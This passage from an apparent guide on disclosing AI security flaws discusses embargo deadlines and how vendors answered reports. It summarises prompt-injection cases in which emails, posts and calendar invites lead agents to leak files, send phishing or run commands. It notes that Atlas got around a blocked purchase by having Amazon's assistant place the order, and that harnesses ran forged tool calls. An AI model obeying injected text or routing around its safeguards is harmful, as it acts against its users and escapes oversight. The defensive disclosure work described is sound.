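The second finding is a prompt injection in which text in an incoming email makes the assistant send the user's contact list to an outsider. The researcher tests it with two of their own accounts and invented contacts, and it works in 14 of 20 attempts. The researcher should again report to the small company first, because it can restrict what the assistant may send or require approval. The model's developer may also want a report, since other products built on its model could be just as vulnerable. But OpenAI's program, for example, covers agents that OpenAI sells, so the researcher should check whether the text also works on the developer's own agent. If it does, the researcher should file a separate report with the success rate for that agent.

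Before telling the developer about the small company's product, the researcher should read the company's policy, because some policies forbid telling any third party without written agreement. Anthropic has such a rule, but researchers may still report similar flaws in other organizations' services. Anthropic's disclosure policy also asks for a separate report to each affected company. The simplest course is to ask for permission in the first report.

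A researcher may find a jailbreak that gets models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to help with cyberattacks. If it works on Fable 5, Anthropic's cyber program is a good place to start, because it requires no NDA and allows the researcher to report to the other companies too. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its Safety Bug Bounty but will consider flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a definite fix, so a report that explains both has some chance of being accepted. Google's feedback button records a bad answer but has no place to explain the method, so the researcher will probably need to go through a personal contact there or CERT/CC.

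FLARE-AI can save some of this work, since the researcher can fill in one form and send the same report to everyone. Its suggested recipients include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive. The researcher should deselect those until the developers have a fix.

If the jailbreak produced biological weapons information instead, Anthropic's cyber program would not accept it. The researcher could write to Anthropic's address for jailbreaks and apply to the bounties. They should notify all three developers before signing any agreement, in case the first one makes it unclear whether the researcher may tell the other two developers.

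## Setting a publication date

A vendor can leave a flaw unfixed even after receiving a report. Its engineers have other work, and delaying the repair does the vendor little harm while nobody outside knows about the flaw. Many researchers therefore state in the first report when they will publish. The vendor then knows how long it has to write a fix, test it and prepare an advisory. The researcher also avoids arguing about timing later, when the paper is finished and the vendor is asking for another month.

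Until publication, the flaw is under embargo, meaning everyone who knows about it has agreed to keep it private. Users benefit if the deadline leads to an earlier fix. If the date passes without a fix, they learn of the flaw when attackers do and may have no defense except to stop using the product.

### Project Zero's 90 days

In 2000, CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days before disclosing a flaw. The more familiar deadline today is the 90 days set by Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in its own and other companies' software. Under its current policy (Google Project Zero, 2019; last updated 29 July 2025), if the vendor makes a fix available within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90.

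A vendor can get a grace period if it commits to shipping a fix within 14 days after the deadline. The 30-day wait before details are published still runs from the original deadline, so they come out by day 120. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days. Google had extended deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension on its list, 216 days, was for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

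Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Results under deadlines look much better. Of 1,927 reports since February 2015, when the grace period began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more during the grace period. The other 60 flaws became public without a fix. The grace period accounts for 12 percentage points of the 96.9 percent fixed in time, so a researcher who refuses every extension would publish many flaws days before the patch.

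These figures don't prove that the deadline caused the improvement, because nobody ran a comparison without one. Software companies also got better at updating their products over the same years. Project Zero reports that one vendor responded 40 percent faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But it also understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Some of the gain may therefore have come from vendors delaying work on other people's reports, and the same 90-day deadline may be less effective for a researcher without Google's name.

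Project Zero argues that publishing the occasional unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, which is reasonable for phones and browsers but less convincing for AI agents. Project Zero's reports usually describe one link in a chain of flaws, and an attacker able to build the rest could probably have found another first link without help. A prompt injection, by contrast, may be a few sentences that anyone can paste into an email. Project Zero also concedes that attackers prefer published bugs that need little further work, such as design flaws. A researcher who reaches day 90 with an unfixed prompt injection therefore has more reason than one with a browser flaw to publish a warning without the working text.

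The extra 30 days also matter less for some AI products. If a developer changes a model or filter on its own servers, every user gets the change at once. An agent that runs on customers' machines is closer to ordinary software, because some customers will keep using the old version for weeks.

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the 90-day rule to a language model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes how they made ChatGPT reproduce passages it had memorized from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. Ninety days is long enough to block one way of extracting the data, but probably too short to train a replacement model that has memorized less. A deadline taken from software can therefore expire after the developer has blocked the attack but before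 it has fixed the underlying memorization.

### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly announces each vulnerability report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details (Willis, 2025).

The trial addresses a delay that the 90-day rule doesn't cover. A chip company may fix its driver promptly, but the phone makers that use the chip still have to put the new driver into their own updates. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". With early notice, a phone maker can ask the chip company about the fix before the details are published. A company that sells an assistant built on another developer's model is in a similar position, so early notice could suit AI products too. Willis accepts that vendors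 whose products aren't used in other companies' products get unwelcome attention and no benefit, but says that a minority of the team's reports involve such vendors.

The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero updated *Reporting Transparency*, its public list of these notices. The table for 2026 had 57 closed reports. Vendors had closed 54 of them within 90 days and the other three by day 101. But the table gives a date on which the fix is known to have reached a user's device for only 11 of the 57, so the data doesn't yet let people follow most fixes to the device, as Willis had hoped it would.

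Six more reports were past their deadline and still unfixed. Five concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and the oldest was 231 days old. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) raised the suspicion that Google profits when its team lowers confidence in competitors' products. The reader also noted that half the first notices concerned Google products, and said the team's credibility depended on treating Google like everyone else. The overdue reports suggest that the team does so. They also show that a company can miss a well-known deadline set by its own employees.

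Project Zero generally refuses to give its detailed reports to third parties, including organizations that the flaw affects, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who gets to know. The jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could have the same problems. However, the developers it notified would each have a model to fix, so there is more reason to tell them than to tell a customer that can only wait for a patch.

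### A calendar for Black Hat Europe

Conference talks have fixed dates, which rarely match a disclosure deadline. Black Hat (2026) closed submissions for its London conference on 22 July 2026, and the talks begin on 9 December. If a researcher reported a flaw to the vendor on the day submissions closed and gave it 90 days, the deadline would expire on 20 October, about seven weeks before the talks.

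| Date in 2026 | Days since the report | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 0 | Submissions close, and the vendor receives the report |
| 25 September | 65 | Last day for Black Hat to tell applicants its decision |
| 20 October | 90 | The deadline expires |
| 19 November | 120 | Latest publication date under Project Zero's terms |
| 9 December | 140 | Talks begin |

The deadline expires 50 days before the talk. Even if the vendor used the whole grace period, the details would be published on 19 November, 20 days before the talk.

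The researcher could publish everything when the rule allows. Users and defenders would get the details soonest, but the talk would contain less that is new, and Black Hat tells applicants that its audiences expect research they haven't seen. Alternatively, the researcher could publish a short warning in October, covering which product is affected, what an attacker can do and which setting to turn off, and keep the method for December. This would protect most users about as well as full publication, but defenders would lose 50 days in which to test their own systems.

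The researcher could also agree to stay silent until 9 December, which makes sense if the vendor is making progress and has asked for the time. If the vendor has done nothing, staying silent would reward it for delaying. If the fix came out in September, customers on the old version would get no good reason to update until December.

A conference date can put more pressure on a vendor than a date the researcher has chosen alone. A researcher can delay a blog post by a week, but a conference won't move its schedule for one vendor, and few companies want an audience to hear about a flaw that can still be exploited. This pressure is fair if the vendor has had its full 90 days, but less fair if the researcher waited for the conference's decision before reporting the flaw. A vendor that first hears of the flaw on 25 September has 75 days before the talks begin, but its 90 days would run until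 24 December.

Researchers may also be tempted to delay a report so that the disclosure deadline coincides with the conference. Someone who wanted the deadline to fall on the first day of talks would report on 10 September. The talk would be entirely new, but the vendor would start work 50 days later than it could have. A researcher should report as soon as the finding is solid, whatever the conference's schedule.

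Black Hat asks applicants whether they have told the vendor and whether it may publish the title and abstract as soon as it accepts the submission, which could be as early as 1 August. If the flaw is still unfixed, applicants should say no to immediate publication unless the abstract reveals nothing an attacker could use.

The Gemini researchers had a similar gap between the end of their 90 days, around late May, and their Las Vegas talks in August.

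### Three coding agents and several rounds of patches

At Black Hat USA in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security described flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Developers now let such agents automatically read incoming bug reports and proposed changes, often on a server that also holds the project's passwords and keys. Anyone can submit a bug report to a public project, and Meged showed that a stranger's submission could lead an agent to reveal those secrets or run the stranger's commands. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own project with default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer's careless setup.

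Meged reported the flaws privately, and Witts writes that the three companies had fixed all of them by the time of the talk. The companies fixed them in different ways. Anthropic patched the first flaw, Meged found and reported a way around the patch, and the same thing happened again. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* quotes him as saying each patch showed where Anthropic had moved the boundary, and so where to look next. Anthropic paid bounties throughout.

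Google's advisory of 24 April, in GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), rates the flaw 10.0, the maximum on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Before the fix, the agent automatically trusted its working folder when it ran unattended, and in one mode it ignored the user's list of permitted commands. Google changed the design so that the new version requires explicit trust and enforces the list. It warned that some customers' automated jobs would stop working or fail silently until their owners changed the settings. OpenAI split its process into isolated jobs so that material left by one stage could no longer mislead a later stage with more power.

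The publication dates show that a team can warn customers early and still save the full attacks for a conference talk. Google's customers had an advisory more than three months before the talk. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), a public record of one of the Anthropic flaws, appeared on 23 June. The advisory that GitLab reproduced credits Novee and says that customers with automatic updates already had the fix. The press reported individual findings in late July, and Meged first presented the full attacks in August.

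Meged criticizes the bounties, though he says Anthropic was right to pay and treated his team well. A bounty pays for one specific bug, so a vendor can keep paying generously and regard each bug as closed without changing the design that produced them all. He contrasts this with Google, which named the underlying problem by calling its change an update to the "Trust Model".

Novee tests other companies' software with AI agents, so it benefits when customers believe that patches are not enough. But three successive findings in one product are good evidence that the patches had missed a common cause. Anthropic's approach also has merit, because a narrow patch can protect users within days, while Google's redesign broke some of its customers' jobs. A vendor can ship the narrow patch first, but it should still follow with the redesign.

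Deadlines have the same weakness as bounties. Each new bypass starts its own 90 days, so a vendor can meet every deadline without ever having one to fix the underlying design. A researcher who finds a second bypass of the same boundary could file a separate report on the shared cause, with a later publication date. The advisory or paper should also include the number of earlier patches the attack bypassed. Customers can learn more from that than from a list of closed vulnerability identifiers.

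Other people were examining the same products, and Google's advisory credits Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security alongside Meged. According to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*, Pillar first reported the vulnerability on 16 April 2026 and demonstrated the full attack four days later, and Google had published its advisory and patches by 24 April. That was eight days after the first report, and vendors usually have 90.

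Several teams also studied Anthropic's agent for the code-hosting site GitHub. The Hacker News (2026) reported that RyotaK, of GMO Flatt Security, had told Anthropic in January about a flaw that let an attacker take over vulnerable public projects. Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days and added further protections through the spring, and the flaw became public in June. That same month, Microsoft (2026) reported finding that the agent could expose a project's secret keys when it read material from strangers. A team that planned to hold a finding in this product until August would have risked another team publishing first, although the reported flaws were not all the same.

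### When AI finds the flaws

An embargo works best when few people know about a flaw and nobody else is likely to find it soon. AI tools have made both conditions harder to meet. On 28 April, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) asked members of oss-security, a public mailing list on open-source software security, what they were doing about these problems. Stanley, who works on open-source projects, described an almost unending flood of reports from people who search code with language models.

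Stanley worried that companies that run language models might train on what users type, so a researcher's question about a secret flaw could help a later user find it. He also worried that if one person found a flaw by asking a model, others could find it the same way. He was tempted to treat all such flaws as easy to discover and to stop handling reports of them under embargo. He thought nobody should use a language model to write the patch or advisory for a flaw that was still secret.

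Greg Dahlman replied the same day that the first worry was probably misplaced. Embargoes for flaws reported to these lists last at most 14 days, while a new foundation model takes much longer to train. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for leakage through training to be the main concern. His argument rests on how models are built, so it applies only to leakage through training. He also warned that a service can lose data in other ways, and he doesn't put client data on shared services.

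On rediscovery, Dahlman pointed out that "found with a language model" covers very different amounts of effort. A small model on a home computer may have found the flaw, or a company may have spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search, and only the first is easy for everyone to repeat. He also argued that dropping embargoes wouldn't reduce the work, because maintainers would have to interrupt one urgent repair for another. That is persuasive for a volunteer team with a long queue, but Stanley's basic problem remains. Keeping a report secret doesn't stop someone else from finding the flaw, as the two credits on Google's advisory show.

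#### More reports than maintainers can handle

Anthropic publishes running totals for Project Glasswing, under which it reports flaws that its models find in open-source software. As of 26 August 2026, it had disclosed 2,300 vulnerabilities in 392 projects and knew of patches for 421 of those vulnerabilities, or 18 percent, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io. The vulnerabilities had 462 public identifiers in total, and some had two each.

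The 2,300 reports include recent ones, so the low share of patches doesn't mean maintainers have ignored the rest. Anthropic says it has found more flaws than it has disclosed, because people must check each one first. But if a 90-day clock ran on every report, many could expire with no patch. Project Zero based its deadline on what a vendor could achieve with a limited number of reports, and a volunteer who receives 20 at once can't fix them all in the time allowed for one. A sender with many findings could deliver the most serious first and start each clock only when the maintainer can take on the next.

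The newsletter adds that a maintainer who receives a machine-found bug may not know whether a disclosure deadline is already running, whether anyone else has the same bug, or who to negotiate an embargo with. The reporter can answer most of this in three sentences. They should give the planned publication date and name a person who can change it, state whether an AI tool found the flaw and with roughly how much effort, and list everyone else who has the details. They should also specify what would end the embargo early, such as a public patch, another team's publication or evidence of an attack.

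#### Reports of flaws that do not exist

False reports take up time that maintainers need for real ones. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program used in many other products. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that the project would stop paying for reports at the end of January. The bounty had worked well for years, with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. But in 2025, fewer than one report in 20 was real. Stenberg blamed much of the decline on people who submitted plausible AI-generated text without checking it, and he hoped that ending the payments would remove their incentive.

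The change also takes the reward away from careful researchers, and it can't stop people who report for reputation. But if one report in 20 is real, a maintainer reads 19 worthless ones to reach it, while any deadline on the real one keeps running. A researcher can help by reproducing the flaw on the current version before writing to anyone, and by putting the evidence at the top of the report.

#### Faster attacks after publication

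AI tools also affect what happens once a flaw is public. *Policy Pulse* describes an experiment by Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits, who had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. He asked the model to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to contain whatever runs inside it. The model escaped three times during roughly 12 hours of work. For the first escape, it wrote its own attack on a flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier but had no published attack code. The later escapes relied partly on bugs that developers had already fixed in the source code without recognizing them as security problems.

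This is one expert's test of a model that most attackers could not use. It still weakens Project Zero's argument, last revised a year earlier, that turning a published report into an attack takes a lot of work. If a model can do much of that work in a day, publishing an unfixed flaw on day 90 becomes more dangerous. Once a fix is out, an attacker with such a model can study the patch itself, so holding back the details for another 30 days protects users less than it once did, and a prompt, clear advisory is more useful.

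Early notices may also reveal more than Willis expected. If a notice names a small component, anyone with a capable model knows where to search for the flaw. Naming a large product helps them much less, so a team that copies Project Zero's trial might name only the product.

### The European Union's reporting deadlines

Since 11 September 2026 some vendors have also had legal deadlines. Under Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which broadly means hardware and software sold in the EU, must report when they learn that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.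 The manufacturer sends these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

The Act puts no such duty on an independent researcher. Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity are generally not manufacturers either. A coding agent that customers install is probably a product under the Act, while a chatbot offered purely as an online service may fall outside it.

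If nobody is exploiting a flaw, reporting it doesn't start the 24-hour deadline for notifying the authorities, and the researcher and manufacturer can agree on an embargo as before. If the report contains evidence of real attacks, the manufacturer has to notify the authorities whatever they have agreed about secrecy. A researcher who finds such evidence should include it in the first message and expect to discuss publishing within days. Project Zero's deadline for these cases is seven days, which is longer than the manufacturer has to send its first two notifications.

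## Publishing a flaw the vendor will not or cannot fix

Coordinated disclosure is designed for flaws that the vendor can patch. If no patch is coming, an embargo protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. Meanwhile, users don't know the risk of using the product.

A vendor may be unable to fully fix prompt injection because the weakness lies in how agents work. The user's request and the email that the agent reads both reach the model as text, and no known method makes a model reliably tell which to obey. A vendor can block the wording a researcher reported, but another wording may still work. The vendor can also narrow the agent's permissions so that a successful injection does less damage. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

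Perplexity narrowed permissions in Comet, a browser whose built-in agent reads pages and acts for the user. On 22 October 2025, Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told Perplexity that a calendar invitation could make the agent take files from the user's computer. Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January, 93 days later, but Zenity got around it, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix* (2026). CyberScoop dates the fix that followed to February. TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked* quotes Zenity as saying that users can still open local files in the browser but the agent can't, regardless of the prompt. The restriction works even if the model fails to recognize an attack, but a malicious invitation may still make the agent do other things that its remaining permissions allow.

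### Four replies to a report

A vendor that replies "fixed" may have blocked one input, removed a permission or redesigned the product. The researcher should ask which, get the version number and test again. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) reports that Zenity twice bypassed Perplexity's block on local files.

A vendor's failure to reproduce an attack on an AI agent is weak evidence that the attack has stopped working. An attack that succeeds 30 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of failing three times in a row. The vendor may also have tested a newer model, so the researcher should ask which version it used and how many times it tried the attack.

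A vendor that calls a flaw "already known" has either received an earlier report or found the flaw itself, but it may not be working on a fix. At least two parties have now found the flaw, so an attacker might too. If the vendor has known for more than 90 days, it has already had the usual time to fix a flaw before disclosure, and the researcher has little reason to grant it a new embargo.

A vendor that calls a flaw "intended behavior" doesn't plan to change anything, so an embargo that was to last until the fix no longer has a set end. But the researcher shouldn't accept this reply too quickly, because vendors sometimes apply the label inconsistently.

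Forever Security, a company that studies browser and agent security, reported flaws in the browsers inside five AI coding assistants. In three of them, a developer who opened a malicious project and clicked one link could lose passwords and keys stored elsewhere on the computer. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because the developer had already agreed to trust the project folder. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that the tools are unusable without that agreement, so everyone gives it.

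Weizman has a point about habit, but the vendors' own safeguards provide a better argument against the refusals. Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code both had a check meant to confine a local page to its project folder, and the attack got past it. By including that check, the vendors recognized that trusting a folder is different from opening the whole disk. OpenAI's Codex had no such check, so a researcher would have to argue that it needs one.

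Anthropic declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that another firm, Noma Security, filed the next day. Help Net Security presents the two decisions side by side but doesn't say how closely the reports matched. By 29 October, only Codex and VS Code remained unfixed, and OpenAI had not answered Forever's report of 27 July. Cursor never replied either, but it patched its flaw within three weeks, so a vendor that doesn't reply may still fix the flaw.

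### Bargury's argument against private reports

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, argued against routine secrecy in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025). He objected to vendor programs that ask researchers to report each successful injection privately. Such programs imply that private reporting, rather than public sharing, is the responsible course.

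He argues that nobody can fix prompt injection. If a vendor blocks one prompt, another will appear, often on the same day, so calling the flaw "fixed" gives defenders false confidence. The risk depends on how much power the agent is given, because an attacker who controls it can do whatever it can do for its user. Customers can't judge that choice, and vendors have little reason to hold back a risky feature, unless the public sees vivid examples of what can go wrong.

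Bargury proposes treating prompt injections like malware (malicious software). People who find new malware quickly share its hash, a short fingerprint that lets security software recognize the file, rather than privately reporting an operating system flaw to Microsoft or Apple. Nobody considers malware fixed because one hash is on a blocklist.

However, he doesn't reject private reports altogether. Vendors can take risks without realizing it, and he wants researchers to tell them about mistakes in an agent's architecture. Under this rule, Zenity was right to tell Perplexity that a calendar invitation could reach local files. A researcher who finds one more wording that exploits a known weakness would have no duty to keep it private.

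#### Do private reports produce fixes?

Private reports clearly lead vendors to act in some cases. Google strengthened Gemini's defenses after the calendar report, and Perplexity cut off its agent's access to files. But both companies changed the systems around the model, and Bargury also wants flaws in those systems reported privately. These cases are evidence against a blanket refusal to report, which he does not defend.

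Anthropic's results for Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets its model operate the user's browser, are a better test of his claim that blocking prompts does little. Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library it uses to train its models, so a single example can help a model resist similar attacks, which a blocklist would not do. @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026) describes Anthropic's current test, in which professional attackers wrote 129 scenarios and the company ran each ten times per configuration. Without extra safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8 percent against the newer Opus 5. With a scanner for suspicious content and a check on each action, none succeeded against Opus 5.

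Those are large improvements, but the attackers wrote their scenarios against another model, Opus 4.7. An attacker who studied Opus 5 with its safeguards switched on might do better. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. When Opus 4.5 ran with the scanner, attacks succeeded 0.00 percent of the time on Anthropic's old test but 16.7 percent of the time on the new one, so a score of zero on known attacks doesn't show that new ones will fail. Still, training evidently makes attacks harder, so "can't be fixed" is too strong if it means that vendors can't reduce the risk.

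#### Do published examples help attackers first?

Publishing a prompt injection is riskier than publishing a malware fingerprint. A hash identifies a malicious file but can't infect anyone, whereas the text of a prompt injection is the attack itself. Publishing a hash of that text instead would be nearly useless because changing one word produces a different hash. Malware fingerprints also usually describe files that criminals already have, while a new prompt may be unknown to them until a researcher publishes it.

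The comparison works better when attackers are already using the material. Zenity (2026) describes a campaign that stole passwords and keys through "skills", packages of instructions that people install to teach an agent a task. The attackers copied legitimate skills and later added malicious instructions. Vercel, which ran the registry, and GitHub removed the listings within hours of Zenity's disclosure, whereas a 90-day embargo would have helped only the attackers.

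Defenders can use the exact text of a new prompt injection to test their own agents, but most users can't run tests. These users need to know what the agent might do and how to limit it. A video of an agent sharing someone's files gives them the vivid example Bargury wants without giving attackers the text.

#### Does Zenity's business affect the argument?

If vendors can't fix prompt injection, their customers have more reason to buy protection from a company like Zenity. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding the week of its 2026 Black Hat talks, and its account of that week ends with an invitation to sign up for a demonstration.

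A vendor also benefits from private reports, because its customers don't see how many attacks have succeeded. Neither interest shows which side is right. OpenAI would benefit from the opposite claim, but it agrees that nobody is likely to solve prompt injection completely, so that claim doesn't depend on trusting Zenity. The claim that patches do little deserves more skepticism, because Zenity has an interest in it and the evidence is mixed.

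### Zenity's study of five AI browsers

On 5 August 2026, Bargury and Stav Cohen presented Zenity's study at Black Hat USA. They had attacked five products that let an agent act in the user's browser. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports more than 20 security issues in total, while NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports around 20.

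The attacks exploited the agents' ability to read one website and act on another. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one site from interfering with another, so a page of jokes can't read the email open in the next tab. But an agent with access to both can read instructions on the joke page and carry them out in the email account. Zenity demonstrated an email that led Claude in Chrome to share the user's entire Google Drive, and a social media post that led OpenAI's Atlas browser to send phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts.

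In another test, Atlas put goods in an Amazon cart with an attacker's delivery address, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked the purchase. Atlas then sent Amazon's shopping assistant a request to place the order, and the assistant placed it. The request looked like an ordinary one from the customer. Each vendor could therefore say that its product had worked as designed, though the customer would have paid for the goods.

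| Vendor and product | When Zenity reported | Vendor's answer | State at the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini in Chrome | Before the talk | Patched and paid $1,000 | All reported flaws patched |
| Perplexity, Comet | From October 2025 | Restricted the agent's access to files | File flaw fixed, but not every reported flaw |
| OpenAI, Atlas | January 2026 | Said that an update had addressed the issue | Unpatched, according to SecurityWeek |
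| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | December 2025 and January 2026 | Classed the reports as "informative" | Unpatched, according to SecurityWeek |
| Microsoft, Copilot in Edge | Before the talk | No individual answer in the press accounts | Not all reported flaws patched |

SC Media (2026) reports that only Google patched everything. The other companies said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, had seen them before, or didn't think them worth fixing. SC Media doesn't say which company gave which answer. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* adds that some vendors called the behavior intended functionality. Attributing any of these answers to Microsoft would be a guess.

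OpenAI's reply conflicts with the press account. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* (2026) says that OpenAI acknowledged the January report and that the flaw remained unpatched. OpenAI told WIRED that it had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue and strengthen Atlas's protections. Both could be true if the update made the attack harder without stopping it. Without a dated retest, which would settle the matter, a careful writer should print both statements.

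On bug bounty platforms, Anthropic's label, "informative," usually means that a report contains something useful but doesn't call for an immediate fix. Users can't tell from the label whether Anthropic thought the attack unlikely, already knew about the weakness or considered the behavior acceptable. On 26 August, three weeks after the talk, Anthropic made the extension available on all paid plans with the new check on each action, but this doesn't show that Zenity's reports prompted the check.

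Bargury told the press that this "is not a bug we can patch away". Google patched the paths that Zenity reported, but another may exist, so the patches don't disprove his claim. Still, five vendors faced the same general weakness, and only one closed every path it was told about. The remaining risk therefore depends partly on vendors' choices, and publication lets customers compare those choices.

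Zenity gave OpenAI ample notice, waiting at least six months after its January report, about twice Project Zero's usual period. Publishing technical posts on Atlas and Claude on the day of the talk is harder to defend if both attacks still worked. The general danger was already known by then. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in June LayerX had also tricked several AI browsers into leaking login details. Zenity could have warned users just as clearly without detailed posts on the attacks.

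#### When the vendor retires the product

OpenAI had already announced that it would close Atlas on 9 August, four days after the talk. That would end the exposure in Atlas itself, but OpenAI was moving users to a Chrome extension and to browsing features in its desktop app. OpenAI says the strengthened protections now cover browsing in the new ChatGPT app. A researcher would have to test the replacements before saying whether their users are safe.

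Anthropic's Claude Dispatch raises the same problem. Dispatch lets people send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer. Forever found that a malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on that computer. Lyons reports in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw* that Anthropic had known about the flaw since May and had not fixed it. By 4 November Anthropic was retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues in *ThisBash Escape* that other Claude features also let the web direct an agent on the user's machine. If so, retiring Dispatch is at best a partial fix. Weizman's company sells controls for browser extensions, however, and would benefit if readers agreed.

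### CoreBreak: flaws that vendors could fix

At the same conference, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi of the company Stealth presented CoreBreak, a set of flaws in software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel for building and running agents. Normally, the harness runs a tool only when the model instructs it to. In these products, someone could supply data that looked like such an instruction, or like a person's approval of one, and the harness would act on it. In several cases the model never ran, so safeguards inside the model could not have stopped the attack.

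The flaw was a missing check in ordinary software, and all three vendors could add one. According to The Hacker News (2026), AWS made its hosted service reject instructions supplied by callers. Google made its software compare each approval with the tool call on record. Vercel now requires a one-time authorization tied to an instruction the model actually gave. None of these fixes depends on a model recognizing malicious text, which is why private reporting worked better here than for many prompt injections.

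The fixes left one comparable path open in Strands, AWS's open-source software for building agents, on which the researchers say AWS built its hosted harness. If the latest message contains a tool instruction, Strands still runs the tool without calling the model. In April someone proposed removing this shortcut, warning that outsiders might exploit it. The project closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it, and The Hacker News found the shortcut still there on 5 August.

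Ingber and Ivgi say AWS told them that the behavior falls on the customer's side of its "shared responsibility model", which divides security duties between AWS and its customers. AWS responded by telling developers, in a new documentation page, not to let callers shape the message history. AWS has a reasonable case, because it receives the caller's message and can check it in its hosted service, while the developer decides what a caller may send in an application built on Strands.

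But developers who installed Strands earlier may never read the new page. The code also has a separate, narrower path for resuming work that the agent itself paused, so the need to resume work doesn't by itself justify the shortcut. Other applications might rely on the shortcut, and removing it could break them. AWS could reduce that risk by turning the shortcut off by default and letting developers who need it turn it on.

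### Saying who remains exposed

A useful warning names the affected product, the conditions an attacker needs and the state of the fix on a particular date. For CoreBreak, the conditions and the state of the fix differ widely between products. A warning that "hackers can take over AWS agents" would alarm customers of the hosted service, who no longer need to do anything, and would not help Strands developers work out whether they are at risk.

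| Product | What an attacker needed | State on 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore, hosted | Permission to send requests to the service | AWS had fixed it for everyone |
| AWS Strands for Python, open source | An application that lets outsiders submit tool instructions or alter stored messages | Shortcut still in the code; AWS had documented the risk |
| Google Agent Development Kit for Python | A way to insert events or tool calls into an agent's session | Fixed in version 2.5.0; older versions exposed |
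| Vercel's packages for running Codex and OpenCode | Untrusted code already inside a Linux sandbox, during a session with access to outside tools | Fixed on 10 July; older versions exposed |

In every case, an attacker could use only the tools the agent already had. An agent that can look up train times is therefore much less dangerous than one that can transfer money. The warning should include this limit so readers know which of their agents to check first.

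A researcher could write four sentences that tell developers using Strands whether to worry: "Applications built on Strands for Python are exposed if outsiders can submit tool instructions or change the stored conversation. An attacker could then run any tool the agent has. AWS considers it the developer's job to prevent this. We last checked the code on 5 August 2026."

CVE records alone are not enough because they can be missing or wrong. Google fixed two related flaws in one release but issued a CVE identifier only for the one that affected default settings. Both of Vercel's public records contained errors, such as the wrong package name in a description, so The Hacker News used the GitHub advisories to match each flaw to its package.

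The warning should also state whether anyone has carried out the attack on real users. Zenity demonstrated the flaws, but an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) describes them as causing significant harm to users' privacy and property. If it is true, a sentence like "We demonstrated this on test accounts and know of no real victims" would make readers less likely to mistake a demonstration for actual harm. The vendors' advisories for CoreBreak don't address whether anyone used the flaws before the fixes, so a writer should call that unknown.

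### What to do after a refusal

1. **Ask the vendor to explain its answer.** The researcher should find out which of the four replies it has given and for which flaw. If the vendor calls the behavior intended, the researcher should look for a setting, check or sentence in the documentation that promises otherwise, and appeal on that basis.

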